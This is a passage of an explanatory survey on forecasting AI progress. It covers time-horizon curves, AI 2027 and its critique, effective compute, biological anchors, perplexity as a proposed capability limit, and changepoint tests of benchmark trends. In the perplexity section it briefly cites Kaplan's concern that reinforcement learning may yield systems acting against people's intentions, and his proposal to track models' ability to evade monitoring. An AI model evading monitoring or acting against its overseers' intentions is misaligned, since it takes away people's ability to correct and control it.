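The opposite forecast came with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", which they defined as a system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

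Their simpler model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Each forecaster divided the probability among three curves. Lifland gave 45% to doublings that all take the same time, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

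If T₀ is the first doubling time and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

t = T₀ · (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α.

As n grows without limit, t approaches T₀/α. With 4.5 months and 10%, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in about December 2028. Solving for the horizon gives

H = H₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)),

or 15 minutes · (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), with t in months. This is a hyperbola with k = 6.58. The next table gives the 80% horizon in hours under each curve, starting in March 2025.

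| Date | Each doubling 10% longer | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| November 2026 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 12 |
| March 2027 | 5.6 | 10 | 38 |
| March 2028 | 18 | 64 | 9,900 |
| March 2029 | 49 | 410 | already infinite |

The full model rises faster than the table because it also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, which bends even the "exponential" curve upwards. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Both got a median of 2027 from this model. Their overall forecasts, which allowed for factors outside the model, had medians of 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

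So far the data don't clearly favour either of the two main curves. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, a 50% horizon of one working week implies an 80% horizon of around eight hours. That is between the table's two forecasts for November 2026, 5.4 and 12 hours, and the gap between those forecasts is about the size of METR's usual error.

### The argument from infinite horizons

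Kwa and colleagues themselves make the theoretical case for a hyperbola, which is that the horizon must eventually become infinite. If an AI system could complete every task that human experts can, however long, at least 80% of the time, its 80% horizon would have no limit, because its success would not fall below 80% at any task length. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system ever arrives, the trend must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

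In a simple model, whether a system's time horizon grows exponentially or faster depends on how its error rate falls. Suppose the system makes errors it can't recover from at a rate of λ per hour of human work. Its chance of completing a task that takes a human L hours is then e^(−λL), and its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is ln 2 / λ. If λ falls by the same percentage every year, the horizon grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. If λ instead falls by a fixed amount every year, it reaches zero on a definite date, and the horizon follows a hyperbola that goes to infinity at that date.

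Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that faster-than-exponential growth has already begun for software tasks with easily checked results. A system that keeps correcting its mistakes can work for as long as the task requires, so beyond some point each doubling of task length should be easier than the last. The argument is weaker for work in which the system can't detect its mistakes.

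Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure that horizons would ever be infinite. METR grades systems on whether they succeed, not whether they outperform people, and people also fail more often at longer tasks. By METR's method, its human testers had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early. Even so, a system as reliable as a person might have a finite horizon.

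The argument also concerns the end of the curve, not its present shape, since horizons could grow exponentially for another decade and shoot up only shortly before such a system arrived. As a second reason to expect an earlier bend, Lifland and Jurkovic argued that the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller for people than the step from one day to two. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a similar effect, but their data don't cover tasks that take months.

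### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the date when the horizon becomes infinite, T₀/α, doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A system that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach a horizon of a trillion years by the end of 2029. When one reader lowered the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

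The model also fixed α at 10%, with no range and little justification, even though few other numbers affect the result as much. titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier in this way. An amateur might finish a one-week job by following tutorials, but a one-year job usually needs someone with years of experience, and an AI system has fewer worked examples of such jobs to learn from.

To test the choice of curve, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's points, each with three parameters. One was the *AI 2027* curve, and in its best fit each doubling took 8.4% less time than the one before. The two curves were almost indistinguishable over the past data, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The close fit also qualifies METR's rejection of the hyperbola. A hyperbola with a large k and a distant t* can be nearly straight on a logarithmic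 scale, so a poor fit for one hyperbola doesn't rule out the rest.

The assumed speedup from AI research tools was also inconsistent with Jurkovic's estimate of 3 to 30%. When applied to past years, the formula implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022.

The ceiling was hard to estimate in a second, more complicated model. To forecast when scores on the RE-Bench research tasks would reach 1.5, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve and set its ceiling at about 2.0 by judgement. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that scores had almost stopped rising. With any ceiling below 1.5, the curve would never reach the target. The simulation used neither fit directly, because the forecasters entered their own ranges of dates.

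The AI 2027 team thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding the errors and promised corrections. They defended their ceiling by arguing that existing solutions to the RE-Bench tasks already scored far above the one titotal's fit implied. They agreed that their choice of α and of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible if growth is faster than exponential. They thought the case that each doubling takes less time than the last is strongest at very long horizons, since going from 100 years to 1,000 should be easier than going from one day to ten. They also argued that forecasters have to rely on judgement where data are missing.

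One of the errors was a widely shared graph that wasn't an output of the model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, rather than the model's 10%, and this difference misled readers. In August, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter took this as strong evidence against *AI 2027* because the graph showed 4 hours by the end of the year. The model's own 10% curve, without any research speed-up, gives about 33 minutes for August 2025, which is fairly close to the reported figure.

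Lifland had already revised the simpler model in May 2025, moving its median from 2027 to 2029. The authors later found a coding error that had exaggerated the speed-up from AI research tools and made one model's median about nine months too early.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a replacement called the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It links time horizons to effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms) rather than to calendar time. The horizon trend can therefore slow down if companies run short of chips or money, and speed up if AI accelerates research. A separate parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon needs more or less progress than the one before.

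With Lifland's median settings, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doubling times shrank and September 2028 if they didn't. The new model forecast one in December 2031, though it still assumed that doublings get easier. About two of the five years between January 2027 and December 2031 came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up its own development. Three other changes added about a year each: slower expected growth in computing power and staff, counting the computing power that experiments need, and updated parameters, mostly for the horizon trend.

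That assumption still had a large effect on the forecasts. Replacing it with a pure exponential moved the date that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, gave for an "automated coder" five years later, to 2034. An automated coder is a system that could replace a company's whole coding staff. A pure exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030 instead. In its January 2026 note, METR pointed out that changing only the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier can move the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for estimating this parameter.

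The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the middle of the year the group had stopped relying mainly on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that people strongly disagree about how far the trend should bend upwards, which leads to very different dates.

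The group now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo put it at 2, assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months and expected an automated coder at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Extrapolations from time horizons and from company revenue gave Kokotajlo almost the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledges that existing views may have influenced them.

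## Compute, benchmark scores and other measures of progress

A forecaster who has chosen a curve must still choose what to measure. From 2022 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's models got only slightly better each year at predicting text, the task OpenAI first trains them on. Yet from April 2024, the best score on the ECI rose almost twice as fast as before. A forecaster tracking text prediction would have expected progress to slow, while one tracking the ECI would have expected it to speed up.

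### Inputs, results and effective compute

Training compute and spending are inputs to an AI system, while benchmark scores, time horizons and the ECI measure its capability. Inputs are often easier to forecast because companies plan chips, power and budgets years ahead. But forecasters must then estimate how much capability the inputs will produce, which changes as researchers find better methods.

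Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute. If this year's methods match the performance of last year's with a third of the compute, a training run of the same size counts as three times as much effective compute. If training compute also grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

Results can speed up even while growth in one input slows. As a made-up example, suppose growth in training compute drops from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year while the yearly gain from algorithms rises from threefold to eightfold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 20-fold a year instead of 15-fold, although a chart of training compute shows a sharp slowdown. Something similar happened in 2025, when OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5 and still got a much stronger system.

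To measure the gain from algorithms, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a standard scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

L is the model's loss in predicting text. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. Better algorithms have the same effect as increasing N and D, so the researchers multiplied N by e^(nt) and D by e^(dt), where t is time in years. Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, so better algorithms raise effective compute at the rate n + d.

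"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" fitted variants of a scaling law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Between 2014 and 2023, that is a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, or about 14 doublings. Training compute grew about a million-fold, or 20 doublings, so it contributed the larger share of the improvement in models.

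The 22,000-fold figure is extrapolated rather than observed directly in the data, and some innovations help only in large models, so a model trained with a 22,000th of a 2023 model's compute is unlikely to match it. The estimate also leaves out everything after pretraining, including reasoning training. This omission may explain why the more recent essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms.

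### How long could the 2018 trend last?

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for the growth in compute that OpenAI had just described. If compute doubles every 3.5 months, the largest experiment uses ten times as much after about a year, but the price of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

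Carey roughly estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost $10 million. A technology company might spend up to $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year, and the trend would reach that sum in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The trend would reach that sum in five to six years. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four more years, so Carey estimated that the trend could last for at most 3.5 to 10 years.

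Carey calculated that each tenfold increase in compute takes 0.97 years, but then mistakenly used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. With this small error corrected, the trend reaches the government's limit after 4.5 to 5.5 years instead of 4.9 to 6.

Carey presented these dates as upper bounds, and the trend ended well before budgets ran out. Eight years later, the most expensive known training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far below even the company limit. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018 that the trend would continue for another five years.

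Carey also compared the trend with the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. Estimates ranged from 200 petaFLOPS-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, to 7 × 10¹³. The median was about 7 million petaFLOPS-days, or 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the trend would have reached by about the start of 2022. The largest known training run came close to the median only in July 2025, with Grok 4. Grok 4's time horizon was under two hours, so training with about that much compute didn't produce an adult's ability to carry out long projects, but Carey had attached the condition that the AI system learn as efficiently as a person.

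Ben Garfinkel, Carey's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's finding in December 2018. The finding didn't change people's view of how much AI had improved since 2012, but it showed that the improvement had required far more compute than they had realised. Each increase in compute had therefore produced less progress than they thought, and future increases should produce less too. Since the growth in compute couldn't last, the pace of progress probably couldn't either.

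One reply was that people might have underestimated how capable the systems of 2018 were. If so, the enormous growth in compute was a reason to raise estimates of those systems' capability rather than lower estimates of the returns to compute. The disagreement depends on how precisely anyone could observe capability at the time, when neither the ECI nor time horizon measurements were available.

Later evidence supports Garfinkel's point about diminishing returns. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain takes several times more compute than the last. But growth in training compute slowed from more than tenfold a year to four- or fivefold, and results still began improving faster in 2024. Garfinkel attributed most of the progress to compute and underestimated how much better algorithms would contribute.

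### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a full forecast on compute. She asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her draft report combined four estimates:

- **The compute required with 2020 algorithms.** Cotra weighted six "biological anchors". The lowest started from the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest from all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, about 10⁴¹. The four in between concerned neural networks comparable in some way to the brain or the genome.
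- **Algorithmic progress.** The requirement would halve every two to three years.
- **Hardware prices.** The cost of a given amount of compute would halve about every two and a half years.
- **Spending.** The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the sum would then double every two years until it approached 1% of GDP.

The forecast date is when affordable compute exceeds required compute. Cotra's median was about 2050.

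Because the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, the date depends heavily on their weights. It depends just as much on how fast the gap closes. If algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two and a half years, the three rates add up to 1.3 doublings a year, and each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by 2.6 years. If it halves the requirement every eight months, as the 2024 estimate for language models suggests, the rates add up to 2.4 doublings a year, and the delay is 1.4 years.

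The estimate of algorithmic progress now looks like the largest error. If the compute requirement halves every two and a half years, it falls about fivefold between 2020 and 2026, compared with about 500-fold if it halves every eight months. The spending estimate erred in the other direction, since the largest known training runs have cost less than $1 billion. The hardware estimate has held up fairly well.

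Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that how much computation the brain uses is no guide to how much a differently designed system needs, and that new methods would make the 2020 requirement irrelevant. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and might be easier to train. Her framework rightly accounts for progress in algorithms, and a forecaster can put in a faster rate. The anchors are harder to repair, because no result so far has shown which of them, if any, is correct.

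### The scaling wall of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many commentators went further and said that AI progress had hit a wall, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied.

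Participants in the dispute confused the return on larger pretraining runs with the overall pace of results. Capability scores from the Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues help to separate the two. In the paper's units, which the ECI later rescaled, the frontier score rose by about 0.55 a year.

| System | Release | Trained to reason at length | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 1.60 |
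| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 1.77 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 (Orion) | February 2025 | No | 2.09 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 2.65 |

Anyone who followed OpenAI's main models up to the autumn of 2024 had good reason to suspect that progress had stalled. Capability rose by 0.17 in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, about a quarter of the frontier's average pace. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, so larger pretraining runs still helped. But the improvement was smaller than the trend implied, and GPT-4.5 scored below o1, which had come out two months earlier.

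The reasoning models gained far more, without a better base model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss and that much of the difference in capability came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI announced o3 about six weeks after the first reports of a wall and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the version that OpenAI released, still five times the old record.

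Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the start of the ECI's faster growth to April 2024, seven months before the talk of AI progress hitting a wall. The cause is harder to identify because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out, companies expanded reinforcement learning, let models produce long chains of reasoning and used more compute on each answer, all within a few months.

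The first evidence on pretraining itself came in November 2026, when OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, the versions before any later training. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The tester shows the model a text one token at a time, records the probability p that the model gave to each correct next token, and averages −ln p. This average, the log-perplexity, is the same loss used in scaling laws, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to that average.

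According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The model typically gave the correct token a probability of 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was larger than three and a half years at the slower rate would produce, so log-perplexity fell especially slowly between GPT-4 and February 2026.

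Raschka takes the chart as proof that pretraining never plateaued. That is true of the whole record, since the loss kept falling and then fell quickly. But the slow decline up to early 2026 also shows what Sutskever and others had noticed, and they were mostly right about the returns visible in 2024. People who inferred a general stall from those returns were wrong.

### Plotting results against compute

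Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of release dates on the horizontal axis. A slow decline in loss over time could mean that more compute had stopped helping, or that OpenAI had barely increased its pretraining compute during those years.

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (David Owen, 2024) tests how well compute predicts benchmark scores. Owen fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and extrapolated them to models with ten times as much compute. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, the average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score and 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel when averaged, so compute predicts broad ability much more accurately than it predicts any one skill.

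Compute has practical disadvantages as an axis because companies often keep it secret and a count dominated by pretraining misses gains from later stages. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods, some starting from compute and others from release date. For their main forecast, they used release date to predict a rating based on human preferences between models' answers, then used that rating to predict the benchmark score. They expected the best agents to score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the start of 2026. The best result at that point was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5.

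Dates are useful for plotting AI progress because they are a proxy for everything that improves over time. A forecast based on dates therefore fails when one of those things speeds up or slows down.

The Rosetta Stone paper shows how to take the two main causes apart. Ho and colleagues write a system's capability as

C = k · ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If ln F grows by g a year and b by b′, then capability rises by k · g + b′ a year. Plotted against ln F, though, the same systems lie on a line with slope k + b′/g. Better algorithms arrive along with more compute, so the chart gives compute the credit for both.

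To avoid this, Ho and colleagues estimated k within families of models that share the same training recipe and differ mainly in size. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series, and their average k was 0.168. For frontier systems, b rose by 0.297 a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, g is 1.61 and capability should rise by 0.57 a year, close to the observed 0.55. A plain fit of capability to compute would have a slope of about 0.35, twice the estimated k.

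These numbers imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. That estimate is very uncertain because k is in the exponent. The first, second and third LLaMA families give gains of fivefold, fourfold and 20-fold, and the full range is from no gain to 50-fold. The method also assumes that algorithms help equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues couldn't test.

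A forecaster can use the same split to ask what happens if compute slows. The Rosetta Stone paper converts capability into METR's time horizon with the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58),

which fits fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. On this basis, Ho and colleagues projected a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The next table applies their central estimates to different assumptions about compute. Halving the growth rate here means going from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year.

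| Training compute | Algorithmic progress | Capability gain per year | Doubling time of the horizon (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows fivefold a year | Unchanged | 0.57 | 4.0 |
| Growth rate halves | Unchanged | 0.43 | 5.2 |
| Growth rate halves | Also halves | 0.28 | 8.0 |
| Stops growing | Unchanged | 0.30 | 7.6 |

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) argue for the third row in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. In the paper's model, the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute, an 80% horizon of one month would arrive seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

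Their model assumes that AI systems won't speed up research so much that progress no longer needs more compute. They describe their experimental support as limited. Still, the gap between 5.2 and 8 months shows how much depends on whether algorithms improve independently of compute, which can't be determined from a chart of horizons against dates.

A combined score also depends on which results go into it. In the Rosetta Stone method, splitting a benchmark into two equal halves makes it count twice, although no system has changed. A single score also hides specialisation. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Anthropic's version of the ECI differs from Epoch's on recent progress. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic includes more coding and agent tasks,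 while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's index.

### The cost of completing a task

Time horizons and benchmark scores usually don't account for the cost of achieving them. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that the cost of running AI agents may be rising exponentially along with their time horizons. If so, part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending more on each attempt.

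A longer task should cost more, as it does when a person does it, so Ord looks at cost per hour of human work replaced. If the cost of a task at a system's horizon doubles every T_c months and the horizon doubles every T_h months, this hourly cost changes at a rate of

1/T_c − 1/T_h doublings a month.

If costs and time horizons double at the same rate, the hourly cost stays constant. If costs double every three months and horizons every four, the hourly cost doubles every year. Ord estimated that the hourly cost of some systems was already close to that of human workers. If hourly costs kept rising like that, AI could become able to do a job years before it was worth paying for.

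Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view of recent gains, and a reader suggested checking it by comparing the two doubling times. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching a given benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Ord's concern therefore applies mostly to frontier systems when they are new. A forecaster interested in economic effects could plot the longest horizon available below a fixed hourly cost. That plot would lag the usual chart by the time prices take to fall.

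### The perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He sees modern AI mainly as the product of training a very good text predictor, and other techniques as ways to harness the resulting intelligence.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. To pass each limit, companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two suggested perplexity as the shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't propose a first limit or name anyone to check that companies kept to the limits.

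Perplexity doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and it reflects better algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute for this reason but isn't sure it is the right measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But Kaplan sees three problems with using loss as a limit.

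Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a report from 凤凰网, gives the figures that Kaplan cited. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

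Companies could also easily game the measure by training a model in a way that worsens its loss but not its abilities. A limit that applied only to pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce systems that act against people's intentions. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the capability of finished systems, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

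Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of the first problem by predicting the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their release dates and the log-perplexity of their base models. At a fixed perplexity, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval of 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. If the result carried over to the leading companies, capping perplexity would only about halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could be even smaller, because the estimate describes a period without a cap, when companies had less reason to concentrate on reinforcement learning.

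The text used for the test also matters. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own code, and Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would exaggerate their improvement. Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, so this bias may be small. To compare levels, companies would still need a common set of texts and a correction for differences in how their models divide text into tokens.

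OpenAI's perplexity figures break sharply from their trend in early 2026, but the ECI and another capability measure, MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR published on 5 December, which is that the discrepancy may arise because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs. METR reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

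OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the rate seen since February 2026, but in about three years at the earlier rate.

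## Testing whether the growth rate has changed

OpenAI's perplexity figures bend sharply in early 2026, and the ECI and METR's time horizons both bend in 2024. A bend on a chart doesn't prove that the growth rate changed, because points scattered around a straight trend can also look bent. A changepoint is a date at which the level or slope of a trend shifts, and statisticians have tests for whether the data support one.

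Without such a test, people can mistake the effect of a start date for a change in trend, as happened in climate science. The world warmed by about 0.05°C per decade from 1998 to 2012, compared with 0.12°C per decade since 1951, and many commentators said that global warming had paused. But a strong El Niño had made 1998 exceptionally hot, and starting the window in that year flattened the fitted line. *Change Points of Global Temperature* (Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell, 2015) searched four long temperature records for changepoints instead of picking a start date, and found no detectable change in the warming trend since about 1970.

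### One line against two

The tester fits the data twice, first with one straight line and then with two lines separated by a break. Each fit leaves residuals, the vertical distances between the points and the line. Squaring the residuals and adding them up gives the residual sum of squares, or RSS. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the tester must check whether the RSS fell by more than it would by chance.

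If the tester fixed the break date in advance, the standard method is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960:

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / q] / [RSS₂ / (n − k)].

RSS₁ is the residual sum of squares for the single line, and RSS₂ is the same quantity for the pair of lines. There are n points, the pair has k parameters, and q is the number of extra parameters the pair has compared with the single line, which has two. The numerator is the reduction in squared error per extra parameter, and the denominator is the typical squared error that remains after fitting the pair. If the trend didn't change and the errors are independent, F is usually around 1. In Chow's version, the second line can start at a different level, so q is 2. If the lines must meet at the break, q is 1.

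A date counts as fixed in advance only if the tester chose it for reasons outside the data, such as a change in how companies train their systems. Testers often try many dates instead and keep the one with the lowest RSS. The largest of many F values tends to be high even when the growth rate hasn't changed, so a date found this way needs a stricter threshold.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is another way to compare the fits:

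BIC = n · ln(RSS / n) + k · ln n.

A lower BIC is better. The first term falls as the fit gets closer, and the second adds a penalty of ln n for each parameter, including any date found by searching. The difference between two BICs is a rough measure of the strength of the evidence. If one model's BIC is lower by d, the data are about e^(d/2) times as probable under that model as under the other.

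### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI applied this method to the ECI in December 2025. It used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. Epoch fitted two lines that meet at a break date, tried 5,000 possible dates and got the lowest RSS with 8 April 2024. At the break, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points per year. In METR's time horizons, Epoch found a 40% increase in the growth rate in October 2024. An increase of that size would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

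Anyone can repeat the ECI calculation from Epoch's published scores. The last two columns of this table show how many points each system is above or below the fitted line.

| System | Release | ECI | Residual, one line | Residual, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 110.0 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
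| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | +7.8 | +6.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | +4.1 | +5.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | −5.6 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | −6.1 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | −6.0 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | −2.4 | +1.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 144.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
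| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | +2.3 | +1.6 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.8 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | +0.7 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | +3.1 | −0.3 |

The single line rises by 10.9 points a year and has an RSS of 237. The two lines have an RSS of 138. With 17 data points, each parameter adds ln 17, or 2.83, to the BIC. The single line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope, so its BIC is 17 · ln(237/17) + 2 · 2.83 = 50.4. The two lines have four parameters (an intercept, two slopes and the break date), so their BIC is 47.0. Epoch converts the difference into a factor of 5.7 in favour of the break, which statisticians usually class as positive but not strong evidence.

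The F test gives a similar result. Adding the break reduces the error by about 98.5 for one extra parameter, and the remaining error is 138.3/14, or 9.9 per degree of freedom, so F is 10.0. If Epoch had fixed the date of the break in advance, the threshold at the 5% level would be 4.6, and an F of 10 or more would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. For a date searched over the range that Epoch used, the threshold is about 9.4 and the chance is about 4%, so the break only just passes.

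Most of the improvement in fit comes from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which came out within eleven weeks of each other and are all about 6 points below the single line. Their contribution to the RSS falls from 105 to 15 when the line can bend. The evidence for a break therefore depends heavily on how slowly the record rose in the year after GPT-4.

### Why so few records make a weak test

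GPT-4 set the only record in 2023, because no system beat it for almost a year. If its score is a few points too high, progress over the following year looks slower than it was. The four earlier scores are even less certain because benchmark results from before 2023 are comparatively sparse. Epoch's interval for GPT-3.5, for example, runs from 104 to 122. Epoch reports that leaving out the early models doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

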